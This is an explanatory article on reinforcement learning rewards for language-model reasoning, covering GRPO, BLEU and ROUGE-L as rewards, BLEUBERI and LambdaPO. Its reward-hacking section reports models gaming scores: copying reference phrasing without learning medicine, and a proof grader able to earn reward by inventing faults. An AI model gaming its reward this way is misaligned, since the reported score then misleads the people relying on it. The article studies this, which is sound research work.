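# Rewarding the reasoning steps of language models in reinforcement learning

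## How reinforcement learning scores written reasoning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and reward. The program attempts a task, a scoring rule assigns the attempt a number, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. AI companies use it to make large language models, the systems behind chatbots, better at problems that take several steps to solve. These models usually write out their working before giving a final answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace.

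The simplest scoring rule checks only the final answer and ignores the written reasoning. This works well in mathematics, where a program can compare one number with another, but less well in medicine, where the answer may be a paragraph of advice that no program can check. A doctor reading that advice also wants to know why the model recommends a particular drug. Researchers have therefore tried to reward the reasoning too. Some count the words it shares with an expert's explanation, some compare the meanings of the two, some use a second language model to grade it, and some measure how much it helps the model reach the right answer. Training raises whichever score is used, even when a higher score no longer means better reasoning.

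### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the question and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and software draws one. The probability of a whole output o for a question q is then a product, as Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaPO*, set it out:

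π(o | q) = π(y₁ | q) × π(y₂ | q, y₁) × π(y₃ | q, y₁, y₂) × …

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens. In this framing, the model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each action an agent might take. A rollout is one complete output, including both trace and answer, sampled from the policy during training. The scoring rule gives each rollout a number, called the reward. Supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative, trains a model to reproduce example texts token by token, so someone has to supply the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, some of which may solve a problem in a way that no example contained.

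An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. A process reward depends on the trace, or on its single steps.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used an outcome reward to train its model R1-Zero, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. One rule checked the answer, by comparing it with the known result in mathematics and by running test cases in programming. A second rule, with equal weight, checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. Neither rule depended on what the reasoning contained. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, which is the baseline for methods that also reward the trace.

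### Group Relative Policy Optimization

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A raw reward means little by itself. For example, a reward of 1 on a question that the model always gets right gives no information about what to change. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, therefore trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second network and compares each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts for the same question.

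For every question the policy writes a group of G rollouts (16 for R1-Zero, 64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments), and the scoring rule gives each one a reward rᵢ. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight rollouts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The advantages in any group add up to zero. The training step raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. To keep the step small, the algorithm limits how much credit it gives for changing a token's probability ("clipping") and adds a penalty for drifting away from a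 fixed reference copy of the model.

Two properties of the formula matter when the reward comes from the reasoning. The first is that GRPO computes one advantage per rollout from an outcome reward and applies it to every token. *VeriGate* (2026) lists this among the method's limitations. For example, if a twelve-step trace goes wrong at the fourth step but still reaches the right answer, that step gets the same credit as the other eleven.

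Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Two rollouts with rewards of 0 and 1 get advantages of −1 and +1, and so do two rollouts with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51. This is harmless with right-or-wrong rewards, but a text-similarity score can take any value between 0 and 1. If nothing else separates the rollouts, a trivial difference in wording can produce advantages as large as a major difference would. Some later variants of GRPO leave out the division.

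### What a reward on the answer misses

If all the rollouts in a group are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens when all of them are right. An outcome reward is called sparse for this reason. If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts will be all wrong or all right is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% for a question the model solves half the time, and about 66% for one it solves one time in twenty.

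These groups are common in practice. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) ran the small model Qwen3-1.7B eight times on each of 37,970 mathematics problems before any further training. The model was right all eight times or wrong all eight times on 51.4% of the problems, so it would have learned nothing from about half the computation used to write answers.

Scoring the reasoning trace is one possible way to reduce wasted rollouts, which occur when every attempt in a group gets the same right-or-wrong reward. Yuan and colleagues argue for it because a right-or-wrong reward cannot distinguish a good attempt that failed at the last step from a complete fabrication. Koyluoglu left the reward unchanged and instead used the results so far to predict which questions would produce mixed groups, then served those more often. This removed between 55% and 96% of the unanimous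 groups and raised the best accuracy on unseen problems from 41.6% to 42.9%, compared with 37.5% for the untrained model. Wasted rollouts alone are therefore a weak argument for scoring the reasoning. The argument is much stronger for questions that the model never solves. As Koyluoglu notes, no way of choosing questions can extract a signal from those, whereas a trace score can still rank eight failed attempts.

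The more serious complaint about outcome rewards is that they reward bad reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning"; a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic or through errors that cancel out. They add that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and that a proof may have no final answer to check.

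Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, examined rollouts with right answers from three language models. Using a judge model (a language model prompted to score another model's output), they found at least one logically invalid step in 20% to 40% of these rollouts. When they trained one of the models with an outcome reward, its accuracy climbed steadily, but the flawed share of its right answers stayed near 30%. The exact figures depend on the judge, and Ding and colleagues found that many smaller judges flag trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions. Even so, the judge would have to be very inaccurate for the true share to be negligible.

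In the same experiments, Ding and colleagues gave correct answers reached through flawed reasoning the same reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on the AIME problems rose more slowly at first but ended up higher. They suggest that a weak model learns something useful from reaching the right answer by a shortcut, but that the shortcut becomes a hindrance once the model can reason properly.

Guessing is the simplest shortcut, and GRPO can amplify it. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that the advantage of a right rollout depends only on how many of the other rollouts in its group were right. One right answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of √15, about 3.87, while a right answer in an evenly split group gets 1. The large weight is useful if the lone success came from working through the problem, but a lucky guess gets the same weight. *GRPO,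 Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the update from a group scales with the standard deviation of its rewards, which is 0.24 for one success in 16 and 0.5 for an even split. A group with one success therefore moves the model about half as far as an evenly split group, but a single trace receives all of the positive weight.

Lucky guesses matter most when a question has few possible answers. Suppose a policy reasons its way to the right option on a fifth of its attempts at a four-option question and picks at random on the rest. It will be right 40% of the time, and half of its right answers will be guesses. This is a concern when training on medical examination questions, which are mostly multiple choice. It matters less in ordinary mathematics. Wang and colleagues classify 56% of the problems in one standard training set as having few possible answers,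 but even among the whole numbers from −10 to 10, a random guess is right less than 5% of the time.

An outcome reward also undervalues some sound reasoning. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) discusses near-misses alongside lucky guesses. A near-miss is a trace whose reasoning is sound but whose answer is wrong, and an outcome reward gives it no more credit than a hopeless attempt.

### The answer, the trace and the step

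A designer can reward the final answer, the reasoning trace as a whole, or each step.

When a model must choose a treatment for a blood clot, a reward on the answer checks whether the last line names the right drug. A reward on the trace compares the whole explanation with a reference trace, which is a worked solution or rationale written by a person or a stronger model, and returns one number. A reward on the step scores "the clot is recent", "the patient has no bleeding risk" and "therefore start this drug" separately.

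The trace reward differs from one rollout to the next, which helps when every rollout in a group gets the same outcome reward. But it is still one number per rollout, and GRPO spreads it evenly over every token, so a false sentence in a trace that scores well is reinforced as much as the true sentences around it. Rewarding them differently requires a reward on each step.

*DeepSeekMath* gives a version of the advantage for that case. A process reward model, a model trained to estimate whether a step is correct or useful, marks every step of every rollout in the group. GRPO normalizes the marks across the group by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The advantage of a token is then the sum of the normalized marks for its own step and all later steps in the same rollout. If a rollout has three steps with normalized marks of +1, −1.5 and +0.5, the tokens in the first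 step get an advantage of 0, those in the second −1, and those in the third +0.5. The first step gets 0 despite its good mark because the marks of the later steps sum to −1. In DeepSeek's comparison, a model with 1.3 billion parameters did better on two mathematics benchmarks when trained with step rewards than with one reward per rollout.

Rewarding individual reasoning steps requires a person or a model to mark them. In their survey *Toward large reasoning models*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2025) describe step-by-step human annotation as often prohibitively expensive. Comparing the whole trace with a reference by counting words costs almost nothing, which explains much of that method's appeal.

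### BLEU and ROUGE-L

Both standard word-counting scores are older than the models they now help to train. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed grading machine translations by how close they are to a professional's translation, which avoids waiting months for human graders. BLEU measures closeness with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words.

For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU computes the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Plain counting rewards repetition, as the paper shows with the candidate "the the the the the the the" and the reference "The cat is on the mat." All seven candidate words occur in the reference, so plain precision is perfect. BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting each word at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the candidate's precision falls to 2/7.

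The four clipped precisions p₁ to p₄ go into a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. Precision alone would favour very short texts (a candidate consisting of "of the" could score perfectly), so BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP. This is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where c is the candidate's length and r the reference's:

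BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

ROUGE-L, which comes from the grading of summaries, measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the candidate and the reference, even if other words come between them. If this longest common subsequence has L words, precision is L divided by the number of words in the candidate, and recall is L divided by the number of words in the reference. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

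### Two sentences about a clot

A small example shows what both scores see. Let the reference be:

*The patient should receive heparin because the clot is acute.*

Candidate A has one word changed, which makes it wrong: *The patient should receive warfarin because the clot is acute.* Both drugs act against clotting, but warfarin takes days to work, and doctors do not rely on it alone for a fresh clot.

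Candidate B is right and uses other words: *Give heparin now, since this thrombosis is recent.*

Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the reference and candidate A have ten words each, and candidate B has eight. For ROUGE-L, candidate A shares nine words with the reference in the same order, all but the drug name, so its precision and recall are both 9/10 and its F1 is 0.90. Candidate B shares "heparin" and "is", so its precision is 2/8, its recall is 2/10, and its F1 is 0.22.

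BLEU needs a longer count. These are the n-grams of each candidate that occur in the reference:

| Length of run | Candidate A (wrong drug) | Candidate B (right, reworded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 of 10 | 2 of 8 |
| 2 words | 7 of 9 | 0 of 7 |
| 3 words | 5 of 8 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 words | 3 of 7 | 0 of 5 |

For candidate A, the product of the four fractions is 3/16, and its fourth root is 0.66. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty. For candidate B, a single zero makes the product, and therefore BLEU, 0. Software often smooths the counts to avoid this. One common method adds 1 to the top and bottom of the fractions for runs of two words or more, which raises candidate B to about 0.13 and candidate A to 0.70.

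If the two candidates form a GRPO group with ROUGE-L as the only reward, the sentence with the wrong drug gets an advantage of +1 and the sentence with the right drug gets −1. Negating the reference scores even higher than naming the wrong drug. "The patient should not receive heparin because the clot is acute" contains the entire reference in order, plus one word, so its F1 is 0.95.

This invented pair shows that the ranking can come out backwards, but not how often that happens in training. Training traces run to hundreds of words, and a policy that understands the case may well share more of the expert's vocabulary than one that does not. Adding a reward for the final answer would catch candidate A's error if the drug were the answer, but not if the same error came in the middle of a trace that ends correctly.

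Papineni and colleagues, who invented BLEU, wrote in a footnote that scores on individual sentences will often differ from human judgments, and that BLEU only has to agree with people on average over a whole test set. Their example was a translation that reads "East Asian economy" where all the references have "economy of East Asia." They also noted that the geometric mean is harsh when one precision is zero, which they expected to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size. Over about 500 sentences, a human translator scored only 0.35 against four references. Such unfairness cancels out when BLEU is used to compare two translation systems. It is much less likely to cancel out in GRPO, which ranks a handful of single texts against each other and immediately uses the ranking to update the model.

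### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. With ROUGE-L as the reward, a policy could learn the typical sentence frame of the reference traces ("The patient should receive … because …"), fill the gap with any drug, and still get most of the available reward without learning any medicine. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training strengthens whatever scored well and stock phrases are easier to find than diagnoses.

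Learned scores are also open to reward hacking. DeepSeek said it left neural reward models, whether for answers or for reasoning steps, out of R1-Zero's training because it had seen them fall to reward hacking in large-scale runs. For the later R1 model, it did use a learned model of human preferences on general questions, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer exposure may lead to hacking, according to *DeepSeek-R1*.

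The work on *DeepSeekMath-V2* shows that a check on the final answer can have the same weakness. Shao and colleagues trained a model to grade proofs by listing the faults in each one and then giving a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. The model's reward depended on how close its mark came to an expert's. Apart from a format check, the reward did not depend on the list of faults, so the grader could earn full reward on a bad proof by giving the right low mark and inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues then trained another model to check whether the faults were real and justified the mark, and they multiplied the grader's reward by this model's score. The average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the marks. However, the same checking model supplied both the quality scores and part of the reward, so some of the rise would be expected even if the faults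 had not become more real.

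## BLEU as the whole reward: the BLEUBERI experiment

Researchers used n-gram scores as rewards years before GRPO existed. In the 2010s they did so mainly for translation and summarization, where each training example came with a human-written text and researchers already compared systems by BLEU or ROUGE. Training on the score raised it but did not raise human ratings.

Google tried this on its neural translation system (*Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, 2016). Because BLEU behaves badly on single sentences, the team used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU counts all runs of one to four tokens, computes precision and recall, and takes the lower of the two. Zeros are rarer with GLEU, but a wrong answer can still score higher than a right one. For the two invented sentences about a clot, GLEU is 0.71 for the one with the wrong drug and 0.06 for the right one.

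Google trained its models first on human translations and then with the reward, subtracting the mean reward of 15 sampled translations, much as GRPO does. From English to French, the BLEU score of an ensemble of eight models rose from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters scored 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, and their average score fell from 4.46 to 4.44. The sample may have been too small, or the gain in BLEU too slight for people to notice, but Google also suspected a mismatch between BLEU and real quality. It left the reward out of its experiments on production data.

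Human ratings fell when *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) used ROUGE-L as the reward for summarizing news articles. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, rose from 38.30 with supervised training to 41.16. But on 100 articles, human scores fell from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10 for readability and from 7.14 to 6.32 for relevance. One summary of a story about the racing driver Jenson Button includes the text "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It has a ROUGE-1 of 50, while the supervised model's far more readable summary of the same story has 41.58. Adding the supervised objective back in raised readability to 7.04 and kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1.

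*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) returned to the idea with modern language models, using BLEU as the entire reward for training them to follow instructions. In the main experiments, the models answered without a separate reasoning trace. The conditions were very favourable to word overlap, with capable models, good references and mostly writing tasks.

### Agreement with human votes

Before training anything, Chang and colleagues checked whether people prefer the answers with higher BLEU scores. They took about 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see replies from two models and vote for the better one, and left out ties. Several language models wrote reference answers to the same questions. For each comparison, the researchers counted the reply with the higher BLEU score against those references as the predicted winner.

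With five references per question, choosing the reply with the higher BLEU score matched the human vote 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer reply. Chang and colleagues also tested two reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to score replies. The model with 8 billion parameters matched the vote 76.7% of the time, and the one with 27 billion 77.6%. The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger model, but 77.6% is probably right because it appears in the results section beside the other figures. By that figure, BLEU is 3.4 points behind the larger model, or about 30 of the 900 comparisons.

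That is close for a method that only counts words. One of the paper's examples suggests that good answers share words when the question largely fixes their facts and format. A user asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The better reply, like the reference, had a heading for each language and the figure 6.1 billion. It had a BLEU of 0.18, against 0.10 for the other reply.

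Ranking replies is harder in GRPO, though, because several replies come from the same policy and may be nearly alike. Two Arena replies usually come from different models and can differ a great deal. The study also excluded ties, where people saw no clear difference.

Agreement depends heavily on the quality of the references. With a single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, both strong models at the time, agreement was above 72%. With one by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, it was 60.9%, worse than choosing the longer reply. A weak model's reference may contain wrong facts, and BLEU then gives a higher score to a reply that repeats them.

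The length of the references also matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references gave only 69.5% agreement. They were 4.5 times as long as the replies, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across reference models, length mismatch and agreement had a correlation of −0.78. Chang and colleagues suggest that a growing number of unmatched n-grams obscures the signal.

The brevity penalty probably contributes as well. With a 320-word reference, the penalty alone gives a 220-word reply a score 16% higher than a 200-word reply. With a 900-word reference, the advantage grows to 51%, which outweighs small differences in wording. As references get very long, BLEU therefore comes closer to ranking replies by length.

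Several references help because BLEU accepts an n-gram that occurs in any of them and compares the reply's length with that of the reference closest in length. A correct reply with unusual wording therefore has more chances to match. In this study, ROUGE-L agreed with people about as often as BLEU did, and so did BERTScore, which compares texts by numerical representations of their words in context. Averaging BLEU with a reward model worked better than either alone, so the two probably measure different qualities.

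### Training on 5,000 hard prompts

Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, from a public collection. People had written just under half of the reference answers, and language models had written the rest. Each starting model answered all the prompts and was then trained on the 5,000 for which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. For this training, the researchers used GRPO with eight sampled replies per prompt, rewarding each reply by its BLEU score against a single reference.

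BLEUBERI compares this with GRPO using the 8-billion-parameter reward model and with supervised fine-tuning on the same references. GPT-4.1 mini judged the models' responses to four sets of instructions. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Starting model | Before | Supervised, one pass | Supervised, equal steps | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
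| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Qwen2.5-7B gained ten points when trained with BLEU as the reward. A random reward brought it no meaningful improvement and made Qwen2.5-3B worse, so the gain came from the content of the BLEU reward. This control matters because other researchers had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. On the 7B model, training with BLEU came within 1.3 points of training with a reward model that takes up to 48 times as long to score a reply.

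BLEU does less well against supervised fine-tuning. One pass of fine-tuning over 5,000 examples takes far fewer training steps than GRPO with eight replies to each example. When Chang and colleagues gave supervised fine-tuning the same 1,250 steps, it beat BLEU on both Qwen models and roughly tied on Llama. They note that no comparison between such different methods is entirely fair. Still, supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to use the references, and it worked at least as well as BLEU on the Qwen models, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the references themselves.

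The choice of prompts mattered as much as the choice of reward. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3 when trained on the prompts with the lowest initial BLEU, 40.7 on random prompts, and 33.4 on those with the highest, which was slightly below its starting score. A low initial BLEU may often mean that the model was not answering the question at all. For example, when asked for headlines about renewable energy, the untrained 7B model produced a programming exercise with some Korean in it. BLEU can easily distinguish such a reply from a relevant one. The official instruction-tuned version of the same model, which had much more training, scored 51.2, so even the best of these runs left considerable room for improvement.

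References that agreed well with human votes did not reliably make good training targets. Chang and colleagues trained the 7B model on references from five language models and found a correlation of only 0.34 between agreement with human votes and the final score, though a correlation based on five points means little. Gemini's references were the clearest failure. The model trained on them scored 34.6, almost no gain. These references averaged about 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512 during training, so even a perfect reply would have lost much of its score against a typical Gemini reference for being too short.

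### Human ratings and factual accuracy

Training with BLEU produced nothing like the garbled summaries of 2017. Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. However, the 7B model trained with BLEU opened 27% of its replies with "Certainly!", a phrase found in fewer than 1% of the references. BLEU cannot have rewarded the phrase directly, and Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency already in the model. This is plausible, since an opening is reinforced whenever the reply that follows it scores well.

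Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of replies from the 7B models without knowing which model wrote which reply. One rated the BLEU model's reply better or tied in 67.5% of cases, the other in 52.5%. Where both had a preference, they agreed only moderately. This is decent evidence that quality did not obviously collapse, but too little to show that the two models are equally good.

Chang and colleagues measured factual accuracy with VeriScore, a program that extracts the factual claims from a reply and checks each one against web search results. The share of supported claims was higher with BLEU than with the reward model on all three sets of questions: 63.9% against 56.0% on short questions about current facts, 84.9% against 81.6% on requests for long factual answers, and 49.4% against 45.0% on history questions. VeriScore's combined measure, which also counts whether a reply makes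 enough supported claims, was higher with BLEU on the second and third sets and level on the first.

VeriScore does not measure whether a reply answers the question, so a reply can score well on facts even if it gets the fact the user needed wrong. When asked the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU model identified the person as Kane Tanaka, gave a wrong date of birth and never stated an age. Most of the 19 extracted claims still passed, including that Tanaka had lived through the First World War and had seen social changes, which counted as two separate claims.

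### Later tests of the same reward

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the BLEU reward again as a baseline for their own method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 random prompts, with reference answers written by GPT-4o mini, and averaged its scores on five instruction-following tests. The average rose from 11.6 to 31.6 with BLEU, compared with 12.6 with random rewards, 36.3 with supervised fine-tuning and 37.3 with a reward model. BLEU again produced most of the gain achieved with the reward model, but the gap between them was 5.7 points instead of the earlier 1.3. The random prompts may explain part of the difference, since Chang and colleagues had also found BLEU much weaker on such prompts.

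Their own method scored 39.8. It has a language model pick out the key words of the reference, about 15% of the text, and rewards a reply for containing them in the right order. A separate reward covers style. In the clot example, "heparin" would presumably be on the list, so naming the wrong drug would lower the reward far more than if it counted as just one wrong word in ten. Inserting "not" before "receive" could still go unpunished.

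Jiang and colleagues also tested the models on mathematics, which they had not trained them for. On a standard set of problems, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 69.4% to 68.0% with BLEU and to 68.3% with random rewards. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 54.0% to 59.9% with BLEU and to 59.7% with random rewards. Since random rewards produced similar changes, neither the fall nor the rise can be attributed to BLEU.

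Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), whose group included *BLEUBERI*'s lead author, reported a less favourable result in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They used ROUGE-L as the reward for models that already followed instructions well. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average rating of the 3B model fell from 3.59 to 3.37, and that of a 1.5B model from 3.21 to 2.62. Human ratings of the 3B model barely changed. The references included casual Reddit answers and the output of an older language model, and a model that already writes better than its references has little to gain from imitating them. Supervised fine-tuning on the same references lowered the 3B model's rating further, to 2.59, so the references were at least partly responsible for the decline.

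Good references can also be useful without counting n-grams. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gave them to judge models and trained on the judges' verdicts. This worked better than supervised fine-tuning on the references or using the same judges without them. In Tibetan–Chinese translation, *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) found that adding BLEU to a reward for similar meaning made the results worse. However, the paper also measured results by similarity of meaning, which favours a reward built on it.

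### From answers to reasoning

Chang and colleagues also sorted some 18,000 Chatbot Arena votes by subject. BLEU did best on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look different. The researchers therefore trained mostly on writing prompts, so the good results come from the kind of task that suits BLEU.

In an appendix, Chang and colleagues describe training Qwen2.5-7B to write out its reasoning between tags before answering, with a small reward for using the tags. The average score was 38.6, against 45.3 without enforced reasoning. BLEU scored only the final answer in this run, so the run did not test BLEU as a reward for reasoning. They had also halved the batch size to save memory, which makes the drop harder to interpret. They note that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems, and most of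 their prompts were of other kinds.

Nobody in these experiments, then, compared a reasoning trace with a reference trace, and there are good reasons to expect worse results from doing so. A question often fixes what a good answer must contain, but it rarely fixes the route. Suppose the reference trace for a multiplication is:

*15 × 12 = 15 × 10 + 15 × 2 = 150 + 30 = 180*

A policy that copies this method but makes a mistake near the end might write "15 × 12 = 15 × 10 + 15 × 2 = 150 + 20 = 170". This solution's BLEU is 0.82 if each number and sign counts as a token. Another policy might double one number and halve the other, and write "15 × 12 = 30 × 6 = 180". This solution is correct and shorter, but its BLEU is only 0.16, or 0.38 without the brevity penalty.

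A reward on the final answer would penalize this error, but BLEU would still favor the longer method. Adding references would help only if they included the doubling trick. Five references may cover most ways of stating that the world had 6.1 billion people, but a hard problem can have many more than five valid solutions, of very different lengths. The trouble with Gemini's long references suggests that BLEU handles even differences in length badly.

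The human votes don't show whether a model's reasoning would make a good reference either, because people voted on replies. A reference answer that predicts which reply people prefer may come with reasoning that skips steps or takes an unusual route. A mistake in reasoning can also spread further than one in a reply. A wrong date in an answer about Kane Tanaka doesn't make the other sentences false, but a wrong number early in a calculation can make every later line wrong, even if most of the words still match the reference.

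## ROUGE-L added to a correctness reward in mathematics

In mathematics a program can check the final answer, so a word-overlap score does not have to carry the whole reward. Yuan and colleagues relied on this in *LambdaPO*. They compared each reasoning trace with the reference solution by ROUGE-L, the score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, and added its F1 to the usual rewards:

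R = correctness + λ × format + β × overlap

Correctness is 1 or 0, the format term penalizes output with the wrong structure, and the ROUGE-L overlap lies between 0 and 1. The paper gives no values for λ and β. The overlap was meant to rank failed attempts, but ROUGE-L scores the whole trace at once. It therefore cannot show where a trace departs from the reference, whereas an overlap computed step by step can.

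### Two changes in one method

LambdaPO also changes how rewards turn into advantages. GRPO compares each rollout with the group's mean reward. LambdaPO compares it with every other rollout in the group:

Aᵢ = average over the other rollouts j of (rᵢ − rⱼ) × wᵢⱼ

The factor wᵢⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the policy finds rollout i more probable than rollout j. If every factor were ½, the result would be proportional to GRPO's advantage before division by the standard deviation. The pairwise rule would also work with a reward for correctness alone, and the overlap term would also work in ordinary GRPO, so measuring what the overlap term contributes requires a run that changes only the reward.

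Yuan and colleagues trained three small models on mathematics problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to competitions, with eight rollouts per problem. They tested them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, on MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and on GPQA-Diamond (198 multiple-choice science questions). These are the average accuracies over the four tests, in percent:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | LambdaPO |
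|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.86 | 51.42 | 53.03 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.18 | 75.40 | 76.49 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54.08 | 55.35 | 56.38 |

LambdaPO beats GRPO by 1.09 points on Qwen3-4B and by 1.03 on Phi-4-mini, which the paper's text reports as relative gains of 1.45% and 1.86%. The result for Qwen3-1.7B is the best of six settings of a parameter that controls the factors wᵢⱼ. The other five gave average scores between 51.38 and 52.09. The averages in the text's discussion of these settings exclude the 2025 AIME, so the same model scores 59.60 there, against 57.72 for GRPO.

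Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points on that test and 0.8 points of the four-test average. The gain on Qwen3-4B equals about one and a third AIME problems. Scores such as 44.17%, which is 13.25 problems out of 30, imply that the researchers averaged several attempts per problem. Averaging reduces sampling noise, but the two AIME tests still make up half of the four-test average with only 60 of the 758 questions. LambdaPO also didn't improve every score. On the 2024 AIME, Phi-4-mini did slightly worse with LambdaPO (47.71%) than with GRPO (48.33%).

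The methods differed more in stability. In a plot of 1,800 training steps, GRPO's accuracy reward fell to nearly zero after step 1,200, while LambdaPO's remained stable. Yuan and colleagues credit the pairwise rule and write that comparing the two methods isolates its effect. However, their diagram shows GRPO with a standard reward and LambdaPO with the overlap added to its reward, so either change may explain the stability and the extra point of accuracy.

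### The overlap term on its own

The text accompanying the ablation figure reports only a "distinct performance gain" on AIME from the overlap alone. The same researchers give numbers in a second paper, *LamPO* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), dated one day later, on a nearly identical method with different training data. *LamPO* compares overlap weights of 1 and 0 on Qwen3-1.7B. With the overlap, accuracy was 46.67% instead of 45.33% on the 2024 AIME (a difference of less than half a problem) and 90.20% instead of 89.20% on MATH-500 (five problems).

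They conclude that the pairwise rule is the main source of improvement. This fits the AIME result, where GRPO scored 42.08%, but on MATH-500 the pairwise rule without overlap scored 89.20%, slightly below GRPO's 89.30%.

I would not rely on either table, because three rows of the second paper's main results have exactly the same numbers as rows in the first paper's table, but under different names.

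*LambdaPO* lists scores for three settings of its own parameter, and *LamPO* lists the same scores on all four tests for three rival methods. Different training methods are very unlikely to produce identical results by chance.

The overlap term may also have rewarded brevity. F1 simplifies to 2L / (m + n), where L is the length of the shared sequence, m the number of words in the trace and n the number in the reference. Against a 400-word reference, a 4,000-word trace can score at most about 0.18, and an 8,000-word trace about 0.10. Yuan and colleagues show a geometry problem on which the GRPO model used about 8,000 tokens without reaching an answer, while the LambdaPO model solved it in about 4,000. They credit the pairwise rule for this too, but if the reference solutions were short, the overlap term also encouraged shorter traces.

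### When every rollout is wrong

Suppose four rollouts are all wrong, equally well formatted, and have overlaps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With correctness alone, GRPO would learn nothing from them. With the overlap added at weight β, the mean reward is 0.3β plus a constant, and the standard deviation is 0.0707β. The advantage of the last rollout is

(0.4β − 0.3β) / 0.0707β = 1.41

The weight β cancels out of the four advantages, which are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41 whether β is 1 or 0.001. Making the overlap term small as a precaution therefore gives no protection in these groups. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same cancellation for groups whose answers all agree. They add a constant of 0.000001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this constant would halve the advantages in the example only if β fell to about 0.000014.

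The same happens when all four rollouts are right. The one least like the reference gets an advantage of −1.41, even if it is a shorter and better solution. LambdaPO can optionally normalize its pairwise advantages. If it does, the ROUGE-L weight cancels there too; otherwise a small weight stays small.

Groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong become more common as a model improves. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of rollouts with zero advantage under a right-or-wrong reward rose from about 40% to 69% during the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding ROUGE-L to the reward would give nearly all of these rollouts a full-sized advantage that depends only on wording.

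### When some rollouts are right

If the group contains both right and wrong answers, correctness supplies most of the spread and the weight matters again. The table takes the same four overlaps and compares the all-wrong group with one in which the rollout with the lowest overlap is right:

| Group | Advantages at weight 1 | Advantages at weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
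| First right, others wrong | +1.72, −0.66, −0.66, −0.40 | +1.73, −0.59, −0.59, −0.56 |

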